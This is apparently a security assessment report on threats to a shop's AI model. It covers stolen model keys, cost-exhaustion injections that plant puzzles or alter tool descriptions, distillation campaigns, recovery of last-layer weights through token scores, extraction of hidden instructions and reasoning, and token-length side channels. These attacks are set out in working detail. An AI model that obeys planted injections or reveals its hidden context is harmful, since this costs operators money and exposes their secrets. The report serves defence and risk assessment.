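### How thieves find and test keys

Developers often leave keys in code they publish on the code-sharing site GitHub, and thieves search for them there. Google and its incident-response business Mandiant found in 2026 that attackers most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026). One group ran a fake portal for people who wanted to join a community of AI users. It tricked visitors into pasting data that contained an active login token, which let the group log in without a password or a second login step.

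A key can also become dangerous after its owner has published it. Developers have long put Google keys for services like Maps into public apps, as Google's guidance told them to. TechRadar's *'$15K bill destroyed a solo developer’s startup'* reports that some of these keys later gave access to Gemini. The assessor should therefore check which services each old key can access today, as well as where the shop keeps it.

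Attackers can steal many keys at once by breaking into a company that stores them. On 16 October 2026, attackers did this to OpenCode, whose console manages its users' keys for AI providers. Users reported charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). Keys can also leak from prompts, as Dragos found.

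In March 2026 an attacker asked an agent for its key. The agent belonged to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and ran in a web app that a researcher had built with AI-written code. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login and left the app open to the internet for several days. METR (2026) suspects that the attacker found it by searching newly registered websites for names related to AI. The shop can keep an agent from revealing its keys by attaching them in the gateway, where the model can't read them. An agent that can run commands shouldn't be able to read the gateway's settings either.

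A thief then has to test whether a key works. One group did this with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts. At a few dollars per million tokens, sending "hi" costs far less than a cent, so it won't trigger a spending alert. The shop is more likely to catch a test by checking where requests come from, since only the gateway should use the key.

Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes what attackers do next on Bedrock, an AWS product that offers several companies' models. They try a model and, if the account doesn't have access to it, fill in a request form with a company name, a website and a reason. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that attackers used only the models an account already had in early 2024, but were trying to switch on others by September. Switching off expensive models therefore helps only if the stolen key has no permission to switch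 them back on.

### How thieves use and resell access

Many thieves sell the access instead of using it themselves. Google found some groups that break into companies and others that run "LLM Mixers", which collect stolen keys and resell access to subscribers. A mixer works much like the shop's gateway, but attaches stolen keys. When a victim cancels one key, the mixer can switch to another.

Jet Night, one of these services, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, so Google believes Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. One of its suppliers made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Sysdig says buyers of stolen access also include people banned by AI companies and people in countries under sanctions.

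In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified alleged resellers in a Virginia court, which let it seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four of the defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It alleges that the network collected customers' credentials from public sources, altered the AI services to get around their safeguards, and sold access along with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. These are Microsoft's claims in a lawsuit, though it could see how its customers' accounts had been used.

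Other people use stolen access to develop their own tools. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig saw someone connect an automated hacking tool to an open Ollama server, the kind researchers have counted in internet scans. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes how the tool scanned a target, matched its software to known flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tried to break in, with the server's model making the decisions. The tool also requested three commercial models that Ollama doesn't offer, so the developer had probably taken a tool that could also use paid services and pointed it at this server.

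Nobody stole a key in this case, and the hacking tool had no victims because all its targets were practice machines on private networks. The developer kept adding features over the eight-and-a-half-hour session. Clark accepts that the tool may have a legitimate purpose but points out that using someone else's server without permission is still illegal. The server's owner would have had higher electricity bills and slower service, but no token charges, since the owner ran the machine.

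### Permiso's leaked key

The best record of what thieves do with a stolen key comes from a honeypot that Permiso, a cloud-security company, set up on AWS in 2024. Several of its clients had had keys stolen, but none had been recording prompts, so nobody knew what the thieves had generated. Permiso switched on prompt recording in the honeypot and, on 25 June, put a working key in a file on GitHub.

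Attackers tried the key within minutes. Over the next six weeks, people on twelve networks used it to check which models were available or to request access to more. Then, on 5 August, one of them began sending thousands of requests. Permiso recorded over 75,000 successful calls in two days, nearly all from one address. The calls came from a chat service whose customers role-played with AI characters. Most of the role-play was sexual, and some involved child sexual abuse. Permiso's timeline places the surge 41 days after the leak, although Krebs on Security (2024) writes that the chat service picked up the key within minutes.

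AWS noticed the published key on the first day and emailed Permiso, which left the key active for its experiment. On 1 August AWS applied a policy that restricts leaked keys, but the policy did not yet cover Bedrock. AWS blocked the Bedrock activity about 35 hours after the surge began. According to Wiz, AWS extended the policy to Bedrock that October. A real owner who read the first email and cancelled the key would have avoided the surge, so the shop should make sure somebody reads such warnings.

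### Who pays and who gets the blame

The owner of the key normally gets the bill. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* states that the holder of a compromised account is responsible for the charges. In February 2026, a three-person software company in Mexico that usually spent $180 a month on Gemini received a bill for $82,314 after a thief used its key for 48 hours. According to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, a Google representative replied that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials. The developers said that paying even a third of the bill could bankrupt them.

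The owner also risks being blamed for what the thief generates, because the provider records the requests under the owner's account. Without its own record of the prompts, the shop can't easily show which requests it made. Recording prompts may also deter some thieves, since a popular program for sharing stolen keys by default skips keys from accounts that record them. But the recordings would also contain customers' conversations, which the shop would then have to protect and delete like its other copies. A smaller record with only the time, source address and size of each request would show that a stranger had used the key, but not what they generated.

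### Measured losses and estimates

Published figures for these thefts mix bills, the value of free credits and vendors' projections.

| Case | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Permiso's honeypot, August 2024 | $3,500 for two days | A bill |
| Mexican developers, February 2026 | $82,314 in 48 hours | A bill, as reported by the victim |
| METR, March 2026 | About $600,000 over three weeks | Value of credits that METR got free |
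| Supplier to Jet Night, 2026 | Nearly $1 million in under eight hours | Charges reported by Google |
| Sysdig, May 2024 | $46,000 a day | A modelled worst case |
| Sysdig, late 2024 | Over $100,000 a day | A vendor's estimate |

The Stack reported the honeypot's bill, which works out to less than five cents a call. Calls in the Jet Night case cost far more, at $2 each, probably because that thief sent longer requests or used more expensive models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, METR did not lose $600,000 in cash.

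Sysdig's first figure is what a thief could spend by using an account to its limits. ADMIN Magazine's *Sysdig Report Highlights LLMjacking and Other Security Threats* reports the later figure as though victims' daily costs had doubled in six months, a much stronger claim. Google has since seen thieves run up more than $100,000 in a day, so losses of that size do happen. But companies are more likely to call in Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, after a large loss than after a $300 theft, and nobody has published what a typical victim loses.

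### How a cheap request causes expensive work

Cost exhaustion means making a service do so much work that it becomes slow or too expensive to run. With a language model, a customer can add to that work by pasting in a long document, asking a question that needs long reasoning, or setting off a chain of tool calls.

Providers bill a model's reasoning as output, but users often can't see it, so its cost is easy to overlook. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted puzzles in web pages that a model read to answer a question. They added instructions to solve the puzzle and use the result to decide a trivial detail of the reply, so the user would still get a correct answer. The most effective puzzles had many small steps that a model could check. In their tests, a Sudoku took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, more than twice as many as a problem from the International Mathematical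 Olympiad.

On one set of questions, the attack increased the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 model 13-fold, from 570 tokens to 7,150. On another, the increase was 46-fold, from 160 to 7,440. The bill rises less because the attack hardly changes the cost of reading the page. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the cost would rise about 4-fold for the first set, whose pages were long, and about 34-fold for the second.

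Newer models were no more resistant. On the first set, GPT-5 used six times its normal reasoning, and the older o3-mini used four times. Three commercial and open-source detectors missed the attack. Paraphrasing the page before the model read it kept reasoning to at most about 1.5 times its normal length, but accuracy fell from 60% to between 40% and 50%.

A chain of tool calls can multiply the cost further. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered the text that tool servers show to a model, so that the model had to call the same tool several times, writing out a long list each time, before the server returned the correct result. Across six models, output per question rose by a factor of 65 to 658, in the most extreme case from 87 tokens to 57,255. The agents still completed most of their tasks, but the attack slowed other jobs on the same machines to about half speed.

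A limit on the length of each answer does not prevent this, because the model writes a new answer at every step. With a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, an agent that takes six steps can still write 98,304 tokens. Zhou and colleagues used a simulator with simple tasks, so the multiples may differ in a real service.

Input also grows with each step, because the application resends the whole context. If the context starts at S tokens and each step adds A, the model processes nS + A × n(n − 1)/2 input tokens over n steps. With S and A both at 5,000, that is 75,000 tokens for five steps and 1,050,000 for twenty. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore multiplies the input cost by fourteen, though many providers charge less for text they have just processed.

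### Why counting requests is not enough

Suppose the shop's model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A request with 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs $0.40 + $0.40 = $0.80. Someone who sends ten of these a minute costs the shop $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. Kumar and colleagues give prices of $60 and $270 for GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models. At those prices, the same traffic would cost $164,160 a day.

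An ordinary web page is far cheaper to serve than an AI response. If a server costs $100 a month and delivers a million pages in that time, each page costs a hundredth of a cent, and ten requests a minute cost $1.44 a day. Some pages take more work than others, but limiting the number of requests usually keeps the total cost low.

That limit works badly for the assistant. An ordinary question might use 3,000 tokens of input and 300 of output, and cost 1.8 cents. Ten requests a minute could cost $259 or $11,520 a day, depending on their length. A limit low enough to make the long requests affordable would also stop a customer from asking a few quick questions in a row.

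If each customer instead has a budget of $1 a day, they can ask 55 ordinary questions but send only one of the $0.80 requests. The application has to check the budget before it sends a request, since the provider charges for tokens even if nobody reads the answer. It can count the input tokens, add the maximum it allows for the answer, reserve the cost of that total, and release whatever the model doesn't use. Without the reservation, a customer could send a hundred large requests at once and spend $80 before the first one was deducted from the budget.

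### Controls on keys and spending

The shop should first replace permanent keys with ones that expire after an hour or so, so that a stolen key soon becomes useless. Dan Moore of the login company FusionAuth recommends this in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, along with limiting each key to the necessary models. But METR's attacker also set up permanent access to the server and could have copied each new key from there. The shop should also prevent its keys from creating other keys or accounts. One thief that Google observed kept creating and deleting accounts to get around per-account limits.

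Per-user budgets stop a customer from overspending but do nothing against a thief who has the provider's key, because the thief's requests don't go through the shop's application. The shop also needs a limit at the provider that covers the whole account, and the assessor should check whether that limit caps spending. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes Google quotas that count requests and budget alerts that only send a message, neither of which caps spending. METR could not set a spending limit on its keys at the time.

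A limit on agent steps keeps one customer request from triggering dozens of requests to the provider. The kettle refund took three, so a limit of six would rarely affect a customer. Zhou and colleagues found that their attack adapted to such limits and used whatever they allowed, so the shop should set them by how much money it can afford to lose.

Billing alerts help staff notice theft that the limits don't stop. The shop has 2,000 conversations a day, and if each takes three ordinary requests, it spends about $108 a day. An alert at $200 would catch a large theft quickly but miss someone who takes $50 a day. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that METR missed a much bigger theft because it often runs large tests and its dashboard didn't show requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding limits. Staff also need time to act on an alert. The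 Mexican developers lost about $1,700 an hour, so they would have lost almost $14,000 if an alert had gone unread for eight hours overnight.

The shop therefore needs a plan for cutting off service that specifies who can cancel a key at any hour and what customers will see afterwards. That person should also look for any accounts the thief has created. In one case Google investigated, an intruder disguised an account as an internal tool for reducing bills.

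A hard spending cap can let an attacker take the assistant offline without stealing a key. If the whole service stops at $500 a day, an attacker with enough accounts can use up the cap with 625 of the $0.80 requests, which takes about an hour at ten a minute. Anna then can't ask about her kettle until the next day. The shop can make this harder by setting a small separate budget for visitors who haven't logged in, so that they can't use up the customers' budget. When a budget runs out, the application can switch to a cheaper model and then to a contact form.

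### Grading stolen access and runaway cost

This report grades stolen model access as inherited. The shop can protect its model keys like any other cloud credential, by keeping them out of public code, making them expire and restricting what they can do. A thief can spend money faster with a model key than with most stolen credentials, so the fix is more urgent, but a cancelled key stops working no matter what the thief sends.

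AI services change the threat of cost exhaustion. Attackers have long overloaded ordinary websites, sometimes with a few requests chosen to be slow, and web teams respond with request limits and timeouts. The shop needs these too, but they let through expensive requests that look normal. A spending limit caps the loss, but it doesn't distinguish a planted puzzle from a customer's difficult question, so the shop pays for both until the budget runs out.

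## Copying the model and extracting its secrets

Spending limits don't stop a customer who pays for every request and keeps the answers. With enough answers, that customer may be able to carry out model extraction, which means training another model to behave like the original or calculating some of the original's parameters. Permitted requests can also make a model repeat its hidden context or text it memorised during training.

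At the kitchen shop, copying the model would harm the provider, which owns it. Extracting the hidden context would harm mostly the shop, and extracting training data may expose the words of people who have never heard of the shop or the provider. The assessor should therefore ask what a stranger could learn by asking the assistant anything, as many times as they can.

### Training one model on another's answers

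Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Suppose a company wants a small model that is good at handling complaints. It sends 50,000 invented complaints to a leading model and saves the replies. It then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more likely at each point in a reply. The company never sees the teacher's weights and doesn't need to know how the teacher works.

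The teacher can also score several of the student's answers to a question against a list of criteria, and further training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The reasoning a teacher writes before its answer is especially valuable, because the student can learn the intermediate steps as well as the result.

Distilling a model is not suspicious in itself. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that major AI companies routinely distil their own models, as Google does to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models, and that academics often distil companies' models for research. The dispute is about copying a model without its developer's permission.

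### What Anthropic counted

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. In September, Anthropic accused seven companies in a second report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

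| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
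| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

The February figures average about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy developer could easily reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by comparing activity across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. That is a normal request, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

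Anthropic linked the accounts to companies using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says the metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is consistent with trying to copy the best model available, although a reseller's ordinary customers might also switch quickly.

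The accused companies have said very little. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that after the September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not answer a request made outside business hours. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that such accusations had "no factual or legal basis". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who once ran a research institute at SenseTime. He calls the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to hold back China's AI industry and points out that distillation is common, but neither his reply nor the ministry's addresses the fake accounts.

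Outsiders can't check the counts, because Anthropic hasn't published the logs or the evidence that connects each account to a company. Even a correct count wouldn't show how much the copied answers improved anyone's model. The totals also depend on the dates chosen. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. That period overlaps with the September report's, so the two figures can't be added.

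### Reports from other developers and governments

OpenAI and Google had made similar complaints earlier in February. In a letter to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI believes Chinese companies now combine the reasoning they collect with synthetic training examples, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferred answers. According to Tangermann's *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission*, Google described a smaller case in which someone queried Gemini up to 100,000 times.

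In September three US agencies, the NSA, FBI and CISA, published an advisory naming six Chinese companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory covers Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and accuses Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The advisory adds weight to Anthropic's account, but the agencies may have relied partly on the same evidence, since Caixin Global (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly promoted the investigation.

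One US government claim is particularly uncertain. In July the White House official Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had copied Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful publicly available model, on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw no evidence for this, and that some pointed to Moonshot's own technical innovations. Anthropic's September report gives the claim limited support. It describes nearly 300,000 requests that Moonshot passed to Claude over ten days, but the vast majority went to Opus, a different model.

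Those 300,000 requests came from Moonshot's own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model. Anthropic says DeepSeek also sent some customers' requests to Claude without telling them, and that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. Some of the forwarded prompts contained working passwords. If this is accurate, the shop's prompts could become another company's training data even if its provider is never broken into. The assessor should ask every router and provider whether it sells transcripts or passes them on, though Dragos's experiment suggests the shop shouldn't rely on the answer.

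### Calculating part of a model from its outputs

Distillation produces an imitation of a model, but attackers can also recover part of the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered some of the weights in the last layer of commercial models.

Before a model picks a token, it represents the text so far as an internal list of numbers. The length of this list is the model's width. The last layer turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which has many more entries than the list. Each set of scores is therefore a mixture of fixed patterns, and the number of patterns equals the model's width.

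In a toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens, two prompts might produce the scores (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 3). A third prompt produces (2, 1, 5, 5), which is twice the first set plus the second. If every further set is also a mixture of the first two, the attacker knows that the width is two and knows the last layer, apart from an unknown mixing of its two columns.

Real services don't normally return a score for every token. But some returned scores for the few most likely tokens and also let customers adjust the score of any token, to steer the model towards or away from certain words. An attacker could raise the scores of a few tokens at a time until they appeared among the most likely, note their scores and subtract the increase. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gave the score of every token.

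This can be cheap. Suppose a small model has a width of 1,000 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and each request reveals four scores. A full list of scores takes 12,500 requests, and 1,000 lists take 12.5 million. If each request uses two tokens at $0.40 per million, the total is $10. That would not trigger a spending alert, but a limit on the number of requests would make the attack very slow. With expensive prompts, a spending alert would catch the attack, but a request limit would do little to slow it.

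The last layer is a small part of a large model, and nobody can run the model with it alone. The attack mattered mainly because it showed that an ordinary customer could calculate exact values that the provider had kept secret. Providers responded by restricting how customers can combine the two features. If a provider hides the scores but still lets customers raise them, an attacker can work out the scores by searching for the increase at which the model's output changes to a different token, though this takes more requests. Removing both features stops the attacks that Carlini and colleagues describe.

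### Why a model repeats its hidden context

The shop's instructions are in the context, so they influence every token of the reply. Models also learn in training that text often repeats, as when an article quotes an earlier sentence. Once a reply contains the first few words of the instructions, the words that follow them can become the most likely continuation. To get the instructions, Anna may only need to ask the assistant to print everything above her message.

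The shop can tell the model never to reveal its instructions, but that sentence is just more text in the context. The shop can also block replies that contain the exact wording, but an attacker can then ask for a summary, a translation or one word per line. Models sometimes invent plausible instructions when asked for them, so a careful attacker asks again in several new conversations. If the same text comes back each time, it is probably genuine.

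Claude's reasoning is also part of the context, and Anthropic tries to keep it from customers. According to Anthropic, one lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Another lab got Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages.

To protect Claude's reasoning, the service returns a reference to it instead of the full text, then uses the reference to look up the text when the conversation continues. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions with them and had Claude turn them back into readable text.

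The 2026 edition of OWASP's list for language-model applications ranks this problem eighth, under the name Hidden Context Exposure. The 2025 edition called it System Prompt Leakage. According to Invicti, the new category also covers tool descriptions, retrieved documents and anything else in the context that users don't see. OWASP advises developers to assume that people can discover all of it, and therefore to keep no secrets there. It rates the severity from informational to critical, depending on what the disclosure makes possible.

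The assessor can apply this advice by imagining that the shop printed the whole context on its home page.

| Content | If every customer could read it | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Be polite and discuss only orders" | Nothing happens | Leave it |
| "Refund at most $50" | Harmless if the refund tool enforces the limit | Put the limit in the tool's code |
| Names and descriptions of the tools | An attacker can write more precise injections | Leave them, and check every tool call |
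| "Don't question a customer's first two refunds in a month" | Dishonest customers claim exactly two | Move the rule into code |
| A discount code for angry customers | Everyone uses it | Have a tool create single-use codes |
| Anna's own order, in Anna's chat | Anna learns nothing new | Put it only in her chats |
| Other customers' emails | Strangers read private messages | Remove the mailbox from the search |
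| The provider's key or a database password | Strangers spend the shop's money or copy its data | Keep it in the gateway or tool |

Moving the refund rule into code hides its wording, but a patient customer can still work it out by trial and error. The shop should choose rules that work reasonably well even after people know them.

A developer has no good reason to put a password in a model's instructions, even if nobody has managed to extract them, because the model never needs it.

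### Memorised text and guesses about the training data

A model can also repeat text that isn't in its context, because training sometimes stores a passage in its weights almost word for word. Suppose the shop trains a small model on five years of support emails to imitate the staff's style. Carl types the beginning of a typical complaint, "I live at 14 Mill", and the model continues with the rest of Ben's address. This attack, called training-data extraction, only requires sending prompts and reading replies, although the search is much faster if the attacker can also see scores for each token.

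Membership inference is a narrower attack that tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Suppose Carl already has a copy of Ben's complaint and wants to know whether the shop trained on it. He compares how well the model predicts each token of the complaint with how well it predicts similar emails that can't have been in the training data. If it predicts the complaint unusually well, the complaint was probably in the training data. This test normally requires token scores. The result hardly matters for a kitchen shop, but if a model was trained only on the records of a debt charity's clients, the result could reveal that Ben was one of them.

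Extraction of training text is difficult to measure. Researchers may count only exact copies, or also passages with a few words changed. They may give the model the first half of a passage and ask for the rest, which is far easier than getting it with no help, and they may report one attempt or the best of a thousand. Some matches are weak evidence of copying, because a model could complete a standard software licence after seeing many other licences. Outsiders don't have a commercial model's training data, so they can only look for the model's output elsewhere, such as on the public web. This misses private text, which people most want to protect.

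Tests of membership inference can also mislead if they compare old articles, which the model has seen, with articles published after its training ended. The attack may then appear to work when it is only telling old articles from new ones by the events they mention. In a fair test, both groups come from the same source and period, and the articles used for training are chosen at random. Outsiders can rarely arrange this for a commercial model.

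A test with good average accuracy can also produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people are in the training data, and a test detects 60% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 60 people correctly and 990 wrongly, so a flagged person has about a 6% chance of being in the data. A stricter test might detect only 5% but wrongly flag just 0.1%. It would flag five people correctly and about ten wrongly, so about a third of its flags would be right. The assessor should therefore ask for the detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate.

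Music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train Claude. The case, filed in January 2026, covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide. Anthropic says its training was fair use. If a model recited a lyric, that would be evidence that the lyric was in its training data, although it might have come from a fan site, a review or a forum post.

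### Defences and their cost to ordinary customers

| Defence | What it hinders | How it can fail | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Large numbers of fake accounts | Stolen identities, stolen keys and resellers | Proof of identity, delays and lost accounts |
| Detection of coordinated requests | Distillation at scale | Attackers mix their requests with other people's | Occasional blocks on businesses whose requests look alike |
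| Less detailed outputs | Calculating internal values and copying reasoning | The final answers are still useful for training, and customers who can adjust token scores can work out hidden ones | Less information for finding errors or judging confidence |
| Removal of duplicate training data | Memorisation of repeated text | A model can memorise text it saw once | Very little, though it may quote famous texts less accurately |

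Removing duplicates helps because a model is more likely to memorize a passage each time it is repeated in the training data. Searching for identical files wouldn't be enough for the shop's emails, because a thread of nine emails, each quoting all the earlier ones, can contain Ben's address nine times. The shop should remove quoted text, and preferably addresses too, before training. Alternatively, it could skip training and give the model a few well-written replies as examples, with invented names.

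The best figures for the other defences come from Anthropic, which is judging its own work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods reduced the data taken by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* explains that this refers to reasoning tokens. The figure is less informative about ordinary answers, which distillers can still collect. It may also miss distillers who avoid detection or have moved to another provider.

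Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection. So a defence that protects one provider can lead to more copying attempts against its competitors.

Anthropic combined several changes. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that accounts created since 31 August can't alter certain earlier parts of a conversation when they use the newest models, because attackers did this to expose the model's reasoning. Some customers had to adapt their software. For example, an application that shortens old messages to save tokens might need changes.

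Anthropic also uses classifiers that block extraction attempts, with a claimed false-positive rate below 0.1%. The shop sends about 6,000 requests a day, so if that rate applied to its traffic, the classifiers would wrongly block fewer than six a day. The true number is probably lower, because few shoppers asking about kettles also ask for the model's reasoning. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts expensive but could annoy an innocent customer.

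Anthropic bears some of the cost itself. It said in an October post that it had turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

### Scraping, stolen code and broken contracts

Model extraction resembles scraping, in which a program copies a website page by page. A competitor could scrape the kitchen shop's prices overnight. The shop can limit how fast visitors load pages and block suspicious networks, but it can't show its prices to every customer while still hiding them all from a competitor. Similarly, any answer that helps a customer can also help train a student model. Unlike a scraper, which can copy only existing pages, a distiller can keep asking for new examples of whatever its student does badly.

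To steal source code or model weights, a thief has to get past a login or misuse someone's access, so ordinary access control applies. A thief who copies the weights from a provider's storage has the complete model and doesn't need to reconstruct it from its answers.

Copying a model through permitted requests may breach a contract without involving unauthorized access. If a company opens one account in its own name, pays its bills and trains a competing model on the answers, the provider's complaint is that the company broke the terms of service. Using stolen cards, stolen keys or false identities makes it a security matter too. Anthropic describes many of these, so its accusations concern more than the use of answers for training.

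The law is less settled. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, asking policymakers not to confuse normal development methods with unauthorised copying. Critics such as Tangermann add that the companies complaining about copying trained their own models on other people's work without permission. These critics are right that the companies are inconsistent, but that doesn't justify using a stolen card.

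The shop's practical concern is usually what its own contract allows. If it plans to train its email sorter on a commercial model's answers, it should check that the provider permits this.

### Grading extraction and exposure

This report grades distillation as altered because the usual defences against scraping, account checks and request limits, are necessary but can't distinguish every distiller from a customer who asks similar questions. It grades calculating a model's internal values from its token scores as inherited because the attacks described here fail if customers can't see or adjust those scores, and removing unnecessary features from an interface is an ordinary fix.

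The risk of exposing keys, passwords and other customers' records through the hidden context is also inherited from ordinary web services. Web teams already know not to put secrets in a page's code, where any visitor can find them, and keeping secrets out of the hidden context removes the risk here. But if the shop wants the model to follow confidential instructions, the risk is new, since nobody can guarantee that a model will use a text without revealing it.

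A model that has to learn from private records creates two new risks, because attackers may extract its training data or infer what was in it. The shop can delete Ben's address from an ordinary database or check who is asking for it, but no comparable check exists for an address spread across a model's weights. Removing duplicates from the training data only makes the model less likely to reveal the address. The shop can avoid both risks by keeping customers' records in the database instead of training the model on them, and fetching only the records that the logged-in customer may see.

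## Leaks through traffic size and response time

Some attackers learn about a conversation without getting the model to repeat any of it. Someone watching a user's internet connection can see the size and timing of the encrypted data, and another customer of the same provider can measure how quickly the service responds. Both are side channels, which leak information through by-products of a system's work, such as the size or timing of its responses.

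### From token length to packet size

Most chat services stream their replies, sending each token as soon as the model produces it, so that users don't have to wait for the whole answer. Web encryption hides a message's content but not its length, because an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. An eavesdropper can therefore often work out the length of each token.

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example from a reply about Portugal. A 95-byte packet carried "Port", and the next packet, of 93 bytes, carried "ug". The tokens are four and two bytes long, so the fixed overhead around every token is 91 bytes.

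If the shop's assistant used the same wrapping and streamed "Your kettle is cracked.", the packets might be 95, 98, 94, 99 and 92 bytes long. Subtracting 91 gives token lengths of 4, 7, 3, 8 and 1, counting the space before a word as part of its token. The last token is almost certainly punctuation, since even the word "a" normally has a length of 2 with its space.

The lengths alone leave many possible sentences. For example, "She has a ... and a ..." has roughly 800,000 completions with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun.

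### Guessing the words

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used language models to choose among the possibilities in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024). Their eavesdropper only records packets, whether on the user's Wi-Fi, at the internet provider or elsewhere along the route. One model guessed the words of a reply's first segment, roughly a sentence, from its token lengths. A second model guessed each later segment from its token lengths, using the previous guess as context. Each model made several guesses, and the program kept the one with the highest confidence. Assistants often use stock phrases, which made guessing easier, and anyone can learn these phrases by collecting sample replies.

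The researchers report reconstructing 29% of the opening segments of GPT-4's replies and inferring the topic of 55%. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes slightly lower figures for the same work, 27% and 53%. For whole replies, the equivalent figures were 5.5% and 38%.

The measures of success were also generous. A reconstruction counted if its meaning was very close to the original, and only 14% of openings matched exactly. A guess that alcohol can harm "sleep patterns" counted as getting the topic right when the reply had said "liver function". Cloudflare adds that a real eavesdropper can't check which guesses are right, and that accuracy varied greatly when the company tried the attack with other prompts and models.

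Cloudflare responded by adding a field called "p" to every message, filled with text of random length that the receiving software ignores. The packet carrying "Port" might now be 100 or 130 bytes long. OpenAI later added a similar field called "obfuscation", and Microsoft copied it.

The provider's padding protects only the connection between the provider and the shop. The shop's application unpacks each message and sends the token on to Anna's browser, so it has to add its own padding.

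### Whisper Leak and rare topics

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper who can't read an encrypted conversation can still tell from packet sizes and timings that it is about a chosen topic. They wrote 100 questions about whether money laundering is legal and sent each 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained detectors on the encrypted traffic and tested them on phrasings that weren't in the training data.

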